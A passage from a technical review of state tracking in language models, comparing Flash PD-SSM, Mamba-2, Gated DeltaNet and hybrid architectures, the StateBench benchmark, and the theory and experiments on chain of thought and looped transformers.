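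Results from mixing Flash PD-SSM and Mamba-2 layers make it less likely that Flash PD-SSM's higher accuracy is due to chance. With all four places filled, accuracy on the longer stories rose with each added Flash PD-SSM layer, from 85.3% with none to 87.8% with one, 88.6% with two, 88.9% with three and 90.7% with four. Five unrelated numbers would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling in that order. The mixtures don't show which places matter, because the order of the layers changes too. The single Flash PD-SSM layer comes before three Mamba-2 layers, but the version with three Flash PD-SSM layers starts with a Mamba-2 layer.

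In the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron-H with four new layers, varying the size of Flash PD-SSM's dictionary of matrices changed accuracy on the longer stories, while accuracy on short stories stayed at about 99.5% to 99.7%.

| Matrices in the dictionary | Longer stories |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 89.89 |
| 16 | 89.52 |
| 32 | 92.44 |
| 64 | 92.90 |
| 128 | 91.10 |
| 256 | 94.44 |

The first row matches the score in the main comparison, so the main result for this model comes from the smallest dictionary. With 256 matrices, the lead over Mamba-2 grows from 10 points to 14.6. Accuracy generally rises with dictionary size, but doubling the dictionary from 64 to 128 matrices lowered it by 1.8 points. If that drop is noise, leads of about 2 points, like those on the 1- and 7-billion-parameter Granites, aren't individually reliable. The leads of 7 and 10 points on the smaller Nemotron-H models are harder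 to dismiss.

### Why would a more expressive layer help with this task?

*Flash PD-SSM* presents the box experiment as a check that better state tracking carries over to natural language. But this version of the box task probably doesn't need a more expressive layer. The paper describes the same operations as Kim and Schuster's base version, and if the sentences name the objects, Mamba-2 layers can already represent a perfect solution for stories of any length.

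Mamba-3's result fits this. Its rotations let it count in cycles, which put it well ahead of Mamba-2 on the four finite-state tasks. That ability has no obvious advantage in stories where nothing cycles, and when the two layers were inserted into the 3-billion-parameter Granite, they scored 85.33% and 85.32%.

Flash PD-SSM's lead, if real, therefore probably comes from how the layer learns. For example, restricting each token to one of a few fixed updates may make it easier for training to find a rule that also works on longer stories. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

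The paper takes the dictionary results as confirmation that accuracy rises with expressiveness. A larger dictionary does allow more kinds of update, but a layer could solve the base version of the task without moving anything between its coordinates. The larger dictionary also has 32 times as many matrices to train, and those extra parameters might raise accuracy by themselves.

The inserted DeltaNet layer has the name that the paper uses elsewhere for the standard version. The box results don't include, at least by name, the version with the wider range, which can make full swaps, so the comparison leaves open how that version would perform.

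Stories that move a box's whole contents would be a better test of expressivity, because diagonal layers like Mamba-2 can't track them at every length. If expressivity matters in practice, Flash PD-SSM's lead should be larger on such stories than on the base version.

### What the score on longer stories includes

Part of the drop on longer stories comes from the mix of questions. By the earlier estimate, only about 6% of the questions in longer stories are about untouched boxes, compared with about half in the short stories.

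The change in questions has only a small effect on an accurate model's score. If the 3-billion-parameter Granite with Flash PD-SSM makes all its mistakes on touched boxes, its 1.5% error rate on short stories means that it gets about 2.9% of touched boxes wrong. At that rate, it would score about 97.2% on longer stories, but it scored 90.7%. The change in questions therefore explains only about 1.3 points of its 7.9-point drop. For the 300-million-parameter Granite, which already gets many short stories wrong, the same calculation attributes about 15 points of a 29-point drop to the change in questions.

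The paper doesn't report scores by length, so the rest of the drop could be gradual or sudden. An average of 90.7% could mean a steady decline from about 98% at 7 operations to about 83% at 26, or a perfect score up to 22 operations followed by about 53% on the last four lengths. A steady decline would suggest that small errors accumulate, while a sudden one would suggest that the model's method stops working beyond a certain length.

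It also matters whether the model can see its own earlier answers. The paper describes the task as predicting the contents of each box "at each step". Kim and Schuster's questions contain no earlier answers. But if a story included the answers after every operation, a model could take the latest list for Box 3, apply one operation and ignore everything before that. A story with 26 operations would become 26 problems with one operation each, much as in chain of thought.

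The researchers generated their stories by modifying Kim and Schuster's program, so they probably kept the original format, although the paper doesn't specify this. The results also make it unlikely that the models saw correct earlier answers, since longer stories would then be hardly any more difficult. The results don't rule out that the models saw their own earlier answers, because one wrong answer could make all the later ones wrong. In that case, the ranking of layers would instead measure how reliably they make single updates.

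Even a very good score would show only that the model generalises to longer stories with the same wording. A layer that learned to track objects in general should also work when the wording changes, which Kim and Schuster's T5 model failed to do on longer stories. Researchers could run the same test on Granite or Nemotron-H with new layers.

### One new layer on a frozen transformer

In an earlier experiment that did start from a transformer, Terzić and colleagues froze Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced its final layer with a single trainable state-space layer. They tested the modified model on parity and A5, with each update written as an English sentence.

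For A5, a traveller moves through a network of 60 places. Sentences about vehicles, such as "I took the bus", move the traveller along a ring of places, while those about going on foot, such as "I went for a run", lead to a different ring. Several sentences of different lengths describe each kind of move, so the model has to recognise that taking a train and taking a plane have the same effect.

The frozen transformer can process the English, so the new layer only has to apply one of two updates when a sentence describes a move and leave its state unchanged at other tokens. A PD-SSM layer could do this with three transition matrices, and the layer in the experiment had a dictionary of six to blend.

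Training used sequences of up to 25 sentences, in batches of 256, for up to 100,000 steps. Within 10,000 steps, or about 2.6 million examples, PD-SSM learned a solution to parity that also worked on longer sequences. According to IBM Research, it was correct up to a length of 40, while other state-space layers performed poorly beyond 15, well within the training range. PD-SSM also learned A5, which the diagonal layers failed to learn.

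The complex diagonal layer fails on A5 and parity for different reasons. The theory predicts the failure on A5. For parity, the layer can represent a solution, but training didn't find it. The real diagonal layer can't represent a solution to either task that works at every length.

Using only one new layer also made the task harder. Terzić and colleagues trained small Mamba models with varying numbers of layers on the symbolic version of A5, and these models learned it at the training lengths but didn't generalise much beyond them. A frozen transformer with several new diagonal layers might therefore have handled 25 sentences.

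The researchers compared PD-SSM only with diagonal layers, not with attention. They could have retrained Qwen's original final layer on the same sentences or put a new attention layer in its place. Without either comparison, the result shows that a good state-space layer can add state tracking to a frozen transformer, but not that the transformer needed a state-space layer to do it.

The test of longer sequences was also milder than in the box experiment, with length increasing 1.6 times (from 25 sentences to 40) rather than 4.3 times (from 6 operations to 26). The researchers used sequences of length 40 to decide when training had converged and reported the best of three runs, so performance beyond the training range influenced which model they reported.

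Putting the new layer at the very end avoids a difficulty in the Granite and Nemotron-H models, where the new layers sit in the middle of the network and many frozen layers have to turn their output into an answer. Terzić and colleagues found that this kind of step can matter a lot. When they replaced the linear map that reads the state of a one-layer PD-SSM with a small non-linear network, models trained on modular arithmetic did badly even at the training lengths. A layer that tracks state well by itself may therefore lose some of its advantage inside a larger model. The drawback of putting the layer last is that no later layers can use the state it tracks.

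### Converting a transformer into a hybrid

Developers can also replace some of a transformer's attention layers with state-space layers, rather than add new layers. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Priming* with Qwen3 transformers of 8 and 32 billion parameters, mainly to save memory and time, because a state-space layer doesn't need to store every earlier token.

They first chose the attention layers that looked easiest to replace and initialised each new state-space layer with the weights of the layer it replaced. They then trained each new layer to match the old one's behaviour, and finally trained the whole model to predict the next token. The conversion used fewer than 150 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3-8B originally.

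This work includes two comparisons that the box experiment lacks. One replaces attention layers with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to tokens within a fixed distance before it. Every hybrid with state-space layers beat this version by at least 5.5% in relative terms on long-context tests, even when the window used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent state. This is evidence that the state-space layers provide a benefit that sliding-window attention doesn't.

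The other comparison is with an ordinary transformer that gets the same extra training. The extra training seems to explain most of the hybrid's gain in accuracy. The best 32-billion-parameter hybrid scored 3.8 points higher than the original Qwen3 on reasoning tests, but when Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained the original transformer with the same recipe, the hybrid's score was within about 1% of it. The new layers' main benefit was speed, with the hybrid generating text up to 2.3 times as fast.

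Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared different state-space layers, using the same source model, training data and share of replaced layers. Gated DeltaNet beat Mamba-2 on long-context reasoning, and the newer Gated KalmaNet beat both. Gated KalmaNet repeatedly refits its memory to the keys and values it has seen, and users can trade accuracy for speed by changing the number of refitting steps. The more expressive update rules did better in this comparison, whereas DeltaNet and Mamba-2 had no consistent order in the box experiment.

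These results concern reasoning and long texts, so they don't show whether conversion improves state tracking. It may not by default, because each new layer starts by learning to imitate an attention layer. If the transformer solved tracking problems by looking up facts when it reached the question, the hybrid may learn to do the same. Later training would have to reward it for keeping a running state instead.

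No one seems to have published a study that converts a pretrained transformer in this way and then measures state tracking on longer inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could convert the same transformer separately with Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and sliding-window attention, and train each version on the same short box stories. Unlike the Granite and Nemotron-H experiment, this one would start from a model with no recurrent layers and include a version, the one with sliding-window attention, that never gets any.

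## Do models built as hybrids from the start track state better?

Hybrid models trained directly on state-tracking problems do much better than transformers, often on inputs far longer than any in training. Ordinary pretraining on text and code has not yet given hybrids a comparable advantage. Much of the evidence comes from Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from a benchmark called StateBench.

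In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues started from the design of Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size. They replaced its sliding-window attention layers, which make up three quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet layers that have the wider eigenvalue range that allows full swaps, and kept attention in every fourth layer. The two models have very similar training data and recipes, so most differences between them should come from the architecture.

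### Looking up a value through swapped pointers

Merrill and colleagues also proved that a hybrid can solve a problem they call state-based recall, which neither kind of layer can solve alone. A program starts with a list of bits, such as 0, 0, 1, 1, at positions 0 to 3. Several variables, called pointers, each hold a position in the list. The program swaps pointers, and the model must then output the bit at the position held by pointer a.

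| Step | a | b | c | Bit at position a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap a and c | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap a and b | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The full task has five pointers and a list of any length. A transformer can look up any bit, but following the swaps is as hard as the S5 word problem. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed transformer can do this for every number of swaps. A recurrent layer can follow the swaps, but its fixed-size state can't store an arbitrarily long list. It would have to store the whole list because the list comes before the pointers, which determine which bits are needed. If the pointers came first, it would only have to store five bits.

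A hybrid can solve the problem with its layers in either order. The recurrent layers can compute where the pointer `a` points after the swaps, and attention can then look up that bit. Or attention can look up the five bits first, and the recurrent layers can then swap the bits instead of the pointers.

Combining attention with Gated DeltaNet layers also helps a model evaluate logical formulas. Barrington's method turns a formula into a list of moves that may be much longer than the formula. If the input ends with enough blank tokens, attention layers can write one move at each blank position, and Gated DeltaNet layers can combine the moves. Merrill and colleagues use this to prove that hybrids with such padding can solve every problem in NC1. Transformers with the same padding remain in TC0. Whether a hybrid can evaluate formulas without the blanks is an open question.

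### Small models trained on these problems

Merrill and colleagues then trained small models on short programs that required state tracking, recall, or both. The programs for state tracking and state-based recall included statements that revealed some intermediate values. The table gives results for the largest problems, with 128 swaps, 128 bits, or both.

| Model | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
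| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | poor | near perfect | poor |
| Gated DeltaNet, wider range | near perfect | 68% | poor |
| Gated DeltaNet, standard range | 22% | 67% | poor |
| Hybrid, wider range | near perfect | perfect | near perfect |
| Hybrid, standard range | 36% | perfect | 57% |
| Chance | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues did well on all three tasks. Without them, its accuracy on state-based recall fell to 57%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing a bit at random. It still scored perfectly on recall alone, so the drop came from tracking the pointers. Adding recurrent layers was therefore not enough, even when the model was trained on the task.

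### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

At full scale, Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens. It needed 35% fewer to reach the same loss on web text. It also scored higher on RULER, a standard test of long-context ability.

| Model | Context method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
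| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The released Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, 14.1 points more than Olmo 3. But the two models handle long inputs differently. Olmo 3 uses YaRN, which adjusts the model's position encoding, while the hybrid uses DroPE, which removes it late in training. When both models use YaRN, the gap is 6 points. Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits hybrids because recurrent layers already keep track of order. They report no version of Olmo 3 with DroPE, so the other 8 points may be partly due to DroPE as well as the architecture.

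These are good results for a language model, but they are weak evidence about state tracking. MMLU mainly tests knowledge. Coding should depend more on tracking, but the hybrid's average on coding tests was 2.5 points below Olmo 3's after the main stage of pretraining and only 1.5 points above it at the end. Those tests also mostly involve writing programs rather than working out what a given program will do.

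*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) gives a hint of where the hybrid's gains come from by comparing how much probability the same two models gave to the correct next token. Olmo Hybrid gave about 3.9% more than Olmo 3 on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% more on function words, such as "the" and "of". Its advantage almost disappeared when the text repeated a long phrase from earlier, which attention can copy.

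Li and Merrill suggest that the recurrent layers may help the model follow who and what a text is about, but they call this explanation speculative. They also ran an "entity tracking" test, in which the model reads a description of two entities with different attributes, followed by 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, and must then identify which entity has a certain attribute. The hybrid did better, staying above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some of them. But the attributes don't change after they are described, so the test measures memory for a fixed fact, not the ability to apply updates.

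### StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced StateBench in November 2026 to test state tracking at each of the hierarchy's four levels. Each problem gives variables starting values, then changes them through a series of assignments. The researchers first generate a problem at the general level, which mixes swaps with ordinary overwriting. They then rewrite its assignments to make easier versions with the same variables in the same order.

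For example, suppose a is 2, b is 7 and a spare variable t is 0. Swapping a and b takes three assignments.

| Level | Assignments | Final a and b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | t = a, a = b, b = t | 7 and 2 |
| Soluble | t = t + 2, a = a + 5, b = b + 95 (wrapping around after 99) | 7 and 2 |
| Aperiodic | t = 2, a = 7, b = 2 | 7 and 2 |
| r-trivial | t = 0, a = 2, b = 7 | 2 and 7 |

This design keeps the number and positions of the assignments the same across levels, so neither can explain differences in accuracy. Each problem comes with one correct final state and four wrong ones, so a model that guesses is right 20% of the time.

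The earlier results for Gated DeltaNet on up to 64,000 assignments come from an experiment on this benchmark that also tested transformers and hybrids. Each model had 275 million parameters and was trained on roughly 5.5 billion tokens of problems with 8 to 256 assignments, following the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Architecture | r-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
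| Transformer, no position encoding | learned, but worse as soon as inputs exceed the training length | does not generalise reliably | not fully learned |
| Transformer, rotary position encoding | learned, holds to about 10 times the training length | does not generalise reliably | not fully learned |
| Gated DeltaNet, standard range | perfect up to 64,000 | perfect up to 64,000 | learned, but worse as soon as inputs exceed the training length |
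| Gated DeltaNet, wider range | perfect up to 64,000 | perfect up to 64,000 | learned, holds to about 10 times the training length |
| Hybrid, standard range | near perfect | near perfect | generalises less far than with the wider range |
| Hybrid, wider range | near perfect | near perfect | generalises further |

The transformers' errors on r-trivial problems are surprising. Every assignment in these problems repeats the variable's starting value, so a model can answer from any mention of the variable. No value ever changes, so the errors can't come from failing to apply updates. The transformers must have had trouble with the length of the input.

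At the general level, the wider eigenvalue range again helped, but no model stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments. Gated DeltaNet with the wider range can represent a perfect solution for any length, so its drop in accuracy after about 2,500 assignments reflects what it learned from training sequences of at most 256.

On StateBench, the model with the standard range fully learned general problems within the training range. The standard range did worse in the small models described above, where Gated DeltaNet was close to guessing after 64 swaps. One possible reason is that a StateBench swap takes three assignments, so 256 assignments contain at most 85 swaps, and some assignments overwrite a value instead. The models' sizes and training data also differ.

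The hybrids did about as well as their recurrent layers alone. Adding attention therefore neither improved state tracking nor caused the failures that Phan and colleagues saw when they combined an LSTM with attention. StateBench's much longer training sequences may have made shortcuts less useful, although nobody has tested this.

Among general problems of the same length, models made more errors when a larger share of the assignments could affect the answer. The researchers tried presenting the training problems in order, starting with those where few assignments mattered. This made almost no difference to the recurrent and hybrid models. Only the transformers with rotary encoding improved, and they improved slightly, within the training range.

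### Pretrained models on the same problems

The researchers also tested models pretrained on ordinary text and code, including Olmo 3, Olmo Hybrid and several smaller models, all trained on similar data. They worded each problem six ways, and the main results use the wording that gave each model its highest score.

Even with this generous scoring, the two 7-billion-parameter models got only about 90% on aperiodic problems, in which each assignment states the new value. All the models got worse as inputs grew longer, even within the 8,000-token limit used in pretraining. On general problems, all the models, whether transformer, hybrid or purely recurrent, scored at chance at every length.

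Olmo Hybrid's architecture can represent a solution to the general problems, but the model did no better on them than Olmo 3. It also failed on the shortest problems, so poor length generalisation doesn't explain the result.

The wording had a large effect. In one version, the values are "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated prose, in the style of RULER, and in another they are entries in spreadsheet cells. On r-trivial problems, small models were near perfect on the magic-number version but close to chance on the spreadsheet version. A model that can look up a value may fail just because the question is in an unfamiliar form, so a test with only one wording could badly underestimate it. Wording is less likely to explain the failures on general problems, where no model scored above chance on any of the six versions.

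A related experiment also found no benefit from mixing layer types. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes hybrids with alternating layers, parallel branches and learned gates, all pretrained under controlled conditions. None of them showed reliable latent two-hop reasoning, which means combining two facts without writing out the intermediate answer. For example, a model might correctly name Anna's teacher and give that person's address, but fail when asked directly where Anna's teacher lives. Like state-based recall, this task requires the model to use one result to look up another, although it isn't state tracking.

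### Frontier models

Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took a harder version of the test, which required them to write out the final state instead of choosing from five options. They did well when updates only overwrote values, but fell to chance on soluble and general problems somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

StateBench problems use roughly 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, so a 10,000-token input contains about 400 to 700 assignments. The longest box stories contain only 26 operations, and the base version of the box task is only aperiodic. These results therefore give no reason to expect frontier models to fail on that base version.

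They also don't help compare architectures, because the developers haven't published enough about how these models work. A model that can run code could also solve most of these problems with a short program. The weakness matters more when updates are spread through a long document or conversation and the model doesn't detect the need for a program to track them.

### The effect of training data

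StateBench compares two recurrent models, both Gated DeltaNet with the wider range and 275 million parameters. The one trained on StateBench was perfect on aperiodic problems with up to 64,000 assignments. The one pretrained on ordinary data was right about half the time on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens. Since the architecture is the same, the difference must come from training.

The pretrained model also had to learn everything else in its training data, which left less capacity for this task. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter models are about 25 times as large and still fell short of the small model trained on the task. Training on ordinary text probably rewards exact tracking too little for a model to learn it.

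Programs in training data usually appear without the values their variables take as they run, which may limit how well models learn state tracking from code. Siems and colleagues tested what happens when the training data includes some of these values. They generated Python sessions in which each command rearranges five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. Printing every variable would make the task too easy, because the model could ignore everything before the print.

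They first fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, Qwen3 with 600 million parameters, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, the model did well if a print followed every command, but its accuracy fell quickly as the prints became less frequent. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task.

Siems and colleagues then trained three models with 280 million parameters from scratch: a transformer, a standard DeltaNet and a DeltaNet with the wider range. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with a print at least every eighth command. The test sessions had 128 commands, with a print every sixteenth command. Over five runs, only the DeltaNet with the wider range tracked the variables reliably.

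Inside that model, a single head tracked the state. It was the only head in the network that consistently set β close to 2, the value that produces a full swap. When the researchers gradually restricted this head's β to the standard range, accuracy fell sharply. Restricting any other head in its layer had no effect.

This suggests that a hybrid doesn't need many state-tracking heads, but its training has to push at least one head to learn the skill. For example, pretraining data could include more program runs with occasional printed values. No one seems to have pretrained a large hybrid with more of this data and then measured its state tracking on other kinds of text.

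### When updates are hidden

Real programs also contain hidden updates, so a model has to track how likely each possible state is. Siems and colleagues argue that linear recurrent layers are poorly suited to this.

Suppose a server is running either version 1 or version 2 of a program, with equal probability. Every hour, it has a 50% chance of shutting down. After each hour, a message confirms that it is still running but doesn't mention the version. The probability of each version should stay at 50%.

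| Time | Correct probabilities | Weights in a simple linear layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| After 1 message | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| After 2 messages | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/8 and 1/8 |
| After 3 messages | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/16 and 1/16 |

Each message rules out a shutdown, so the layer discards the weight on that possibility. The remaining weights no longer add up to one, and rescaling them requires dividing by their total, which isn't a linear operation. The layer can postpone the division until it produces its output, but the weights halve every hour, and after about 24 hours they are too small for standard 16-bit numbers to represent.

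Doubling the weights after every message would fix this example, but in general the right factor depends on the current probabilities, and a linear layer's transition matrix can't depend on its state. A non-linear recurrent network could rescale the weights at each step. Siems and colleagues show the problem for two natural ways of representing the probabilities, so other representations might avoid it. If none does, better training data alone wouldn't make current hybrids track real programs reliably.

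Rounding can make a hybrid less accurate even when every update is visible. Merrill and colleagues found that Olmo Hybrid, after further training on instructions, scored much lower under a common speed setting that had less effect on transformers. Storing the recurrent state as 32-bit numbers brought its scores back to a similar level. They think small rounding errors build up as the layer updates its state. Anyone testing a hybrid on long inputs should therefore check the numerical precision of the software that runs it.

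### Language scores don't reward better tracking

Developers usually choose an architecture by how well it predicts text, which negative eigenvalues barely affect. Merrill and colleagues trained hybrids with and without them at seven sizes up to 1 billion parameters. At the largest size, the average loss on a set of language, maths and code tests was 0.669 with negative eigenvalues, 0.667 without them and 0.682 for a transformer (lower is better). On state-based recall, negative eigenvalues had raised the score from 57% to nearly perfect.

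This may be why Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, all well-known hybrids with layers related to Gated DeltaNet, keep the standard range. StateBench's pretrained recurrent and hybrid models all have the wider range, so its results don't show whether the range makes a difference after ordinary pretraining. Olmo Hybrid has the wider range and still fails on general problems, which shows only that the wider range isn't enough.

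The result also complicates Merrill and colleagues' explanation for why hybrids learn from less data. They treat language modelling as many small tasks. If an architecture can represent the exact solution to a task, it may learn the solution from a few examples. Otherwise it has to approximate the answers with something like a large lookup table, which takes more data. More expressive models should therefore learn faster overall.

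If the hybrid's gains came from better state tracking, removing negative eigenvalues should have slowed learning, but it hardly did. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with their theory, but note that Gated DeltaNet might still be able to solve some problems that transformers can't, even without negative eigenvalues. The gains could also have another cause, such as more stable training.

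*Flash PD-SSM* compares state-space layers on a larger scale, in four 3-billion-parameter hybrids trained on 500 billion tokens. All four follow the Granite 4 design and have the same attention layers but different state-space layers.

| State-space layers | Training loss | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Average accuracy on eight tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.96 | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 1.96 | 57.1% | 59.4% |
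| Mamba-3 | 1.96 | 57.0% | 59.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet with eight Flash PD-SSM layers | 1.95 | 60.0% | 59.7% |

The mixture with Flash PD-SSM had the best average, but it was only 0.2 points above Mamba-3. It gained 2.4 points on LAMBADA, even though pure Flash PD-SSM models do badly on that test. At 100 million parameters, adding attention to every third layer raised their score to 25.6%, almost the same as a transformer's. Flash PD-SSM's weakness at recall therefore seems to matter much less when other layers can handle recall.

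The more expressive layers didn't always score higher. Gated DeltaNet had the lowest average of the four, below Mamba-2. Merrill and colleagues, however, found that hybrids with Gated DeltaNet beat those with Mamba-2 at every size they tried. The two studies used different data and measures, and differences of a point or so may not mean much.

The 3-billion-parameter comparison includes neither a pure transformer nor a test of state tracking. Running StateBench on its four models would show whether their layers affect how well they track state after the same pretraining. If all four scored at chance on general problems, briefly training them on program runs with printed values could show which learns to track state most easily.

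## Can transformers close the gap without recurrent layers?

The S5 argument applies to transformers that answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. It doesn't cover a transformer that generates intermediate tokens before answering or runs its layers more than once, and neither change requires a new kind of layer.

### Writing the state down

With chain of thought, a model can play the shell game by writing down where the balls are after each swap. The table uses the first five swaps of the earlier example, with balls A to E starting under cups 1 to 5.

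| Next swap in the input | Line the model writes |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 3 and 4 | B C E A D |
| 1 and 5 | D C E A B |

To write each line, the model looks up the previous line and the next swap, then applies the swap. Each written line becomes input to the first layer, so the fifth line needs no more layers than the first.

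Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much chain of thought adds for an input of length n. If the number of written tokens can grow in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, including one that tracks five cups. If the number can grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. But about log n tokens add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no reasoning problem where so few would help.

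Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* why short chains add so little. Suppose each written token is a 0 or a 1. For an input of 1,000 symbols, a short chain has about 10 tokens, so there are only 1,024 possible chains. A shallow circuit can check them all at once and pick the one the model would have written. A chain of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many for this method.

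Their main theorem is that a transformer writing T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates. Each token records the output of one gate, and the model looks up that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens. The number of tokens needed to track five cups is therefore proportional to the number of swaps. This proof allows a different transformer for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer works at every length, but it uses idealised attention and slightly modified layer normalisation.

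Written steps also give a model more to learn from, which alone might explain their benefit. To check, Li and colleagues trained some models to predict the running result at each input position without reading their own predictions back. On S5, these shallow models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers, while models that wrote a chain did well. The benefit on S5 therefore comes from reading the steps back. On addition modulo 7, where order doesn't matter, predicting the running results was enough at moderate lengths. They trained new models for each length, so the experiment doesn't test length generalisation.

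### How many steps it takes

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of tokens a hard-attention transformer must write to compute parity grows in proportion to the input's length. This limits how much time a model could save by writing down only an occasional state.

The proof extends Hahn's adversary argument, which fixes part of the input so that each attention head depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. Fixing a few more symbols determines the first token the model writes, fixing a few more determines the second, and so on. If the chain of written tokens is much shorter than the input, the whole chain and the answer can be determined while most of the input is still free. Changing any one free bit changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

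For finite-state problems, a hard-attention transformer needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the input length. The base version of the box task is aperiodic, so in theory it needs none, but the version that moves a box's whole contents does need written steps.

The chain can have fewer than one token per update. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits, the models succeeded if the chain included at least about every third running total. The lower bound applies only to the worst case with hard attention. Soft attention can compute parity with no written steps, although training rarely finds a solution that lasts. Whether training could find a much shorter chain for soft attention is an open question.

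### Errors in long chains

Small errors add up over a long chain. If a model writes each line correctly 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, it gets a 26-line chain entirely right about 97% of the time, but a 1,000-line chain only about 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of a perfect 1,000-line chain, it could make only about one error per 9,500 lines. Errors are most harmful when updates are swaps, because each later line builds on the wrong arrangement. When updates overwrite values, the next write can repair the mistake.

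A model can also write down a state and then fail to use it. In Mozer and colleagues' number-guessing game, Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its reasoning. It correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but then also answered "lower" to a guess of 42 instead of saying that the guess was right.

### Older and newer models

Rezaee and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier with and without an instruction to write out their reasoning. In one task, three people swap what they are holding (an apple, a banana or nothing), and the model must say what one of them ends up with. Random guessing is correct a third of the time. The table shows accuracy first without the instruction, then with it.

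| Model | 1 swap | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 62%, then 84% | 31%, then 35% | 38%, then 36% |
| Mixtral | 66%, then 78% | 37%, then 43% | 42%, then 38% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 50%, then 66% | 28%, then 36% | 36%, then 34% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 100%, then 100% | 32%, then 82% | 24%, then 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% |

Written steps helped the weaker models with one swap, but by five swaps those models were close to guessing with or without them. Writing updates down helps little unless the model can apply each one reliably. Only the larger Llama improved a lot on longer sequences, and even its accuracy fell with more swaps. Each figure comes from 50 stories, so differences of a few points mean little.

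In another task, switches turn lights on or off. Each switch always sets its lights the same way, so a press only overwrites their values. With ten presses, the instruction to write out the steps raised the larger Llama's accuracy from 68% to 98% and Mixtral's from 41% to 78%. Written steps therefore worked better on this easier kind of tracking, perhaps because later presses overwrote earlier mistakes.

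Rezaee and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning even without the instruction, so its perfect scores in that condition don't show that it tracked the swaps in a single pass. On average, its answers got longer as the number of updates grew, almost as consistently without the instruction (a correlation of 0.85) as with it (0.91). A test of what a model can do in one pass therefore has to prevent it from writing out its reasoning, not just leave out the instruction.

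### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block. This adds depth without adding weights, and the number of loops can grow with the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can track any finite automaton on inputs of length n if it loops its layers a number of times proportional to log n. The same weights work at every length, whereas Liu and colleagues' earlier construction needed different weights for each length. If depth stayed fixed, the network's width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n, assuming the usual complexity conjectures.

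An ordinary transformer can contain several copies of the block, so it can use the same construction up to some length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000. That is about four layers for each doubling of the length, compared with one in the idealised merging described earlier. These lengths are guarantees, and a better construction might handle longer inputs with the same number of layers. In their experiments, the depth needed to train transformers on hard finite-state problems also grew with the logarithm of the length.

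Trained looped transformers seem to use a slower method. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied two small looped transformers trained only on final answers. In the main task, the model starts from one entity and follows a series of relations, such as from a person to their employer and then to the employer's city. Training examples had at most 11 relations.

One model ran as many loops as there were input tokens. It kept the current entity at the last position of the input, and its attention moved forward one relation per loop. In the other model, the current entity moved through the sequence by about one or two positions per loop. Both methods need a number of loops proportional to the number of updates, because neither uses the pairwise merging from the proofs. They resemble a recurrent network, except that each loop runs three full layers over the whole input.

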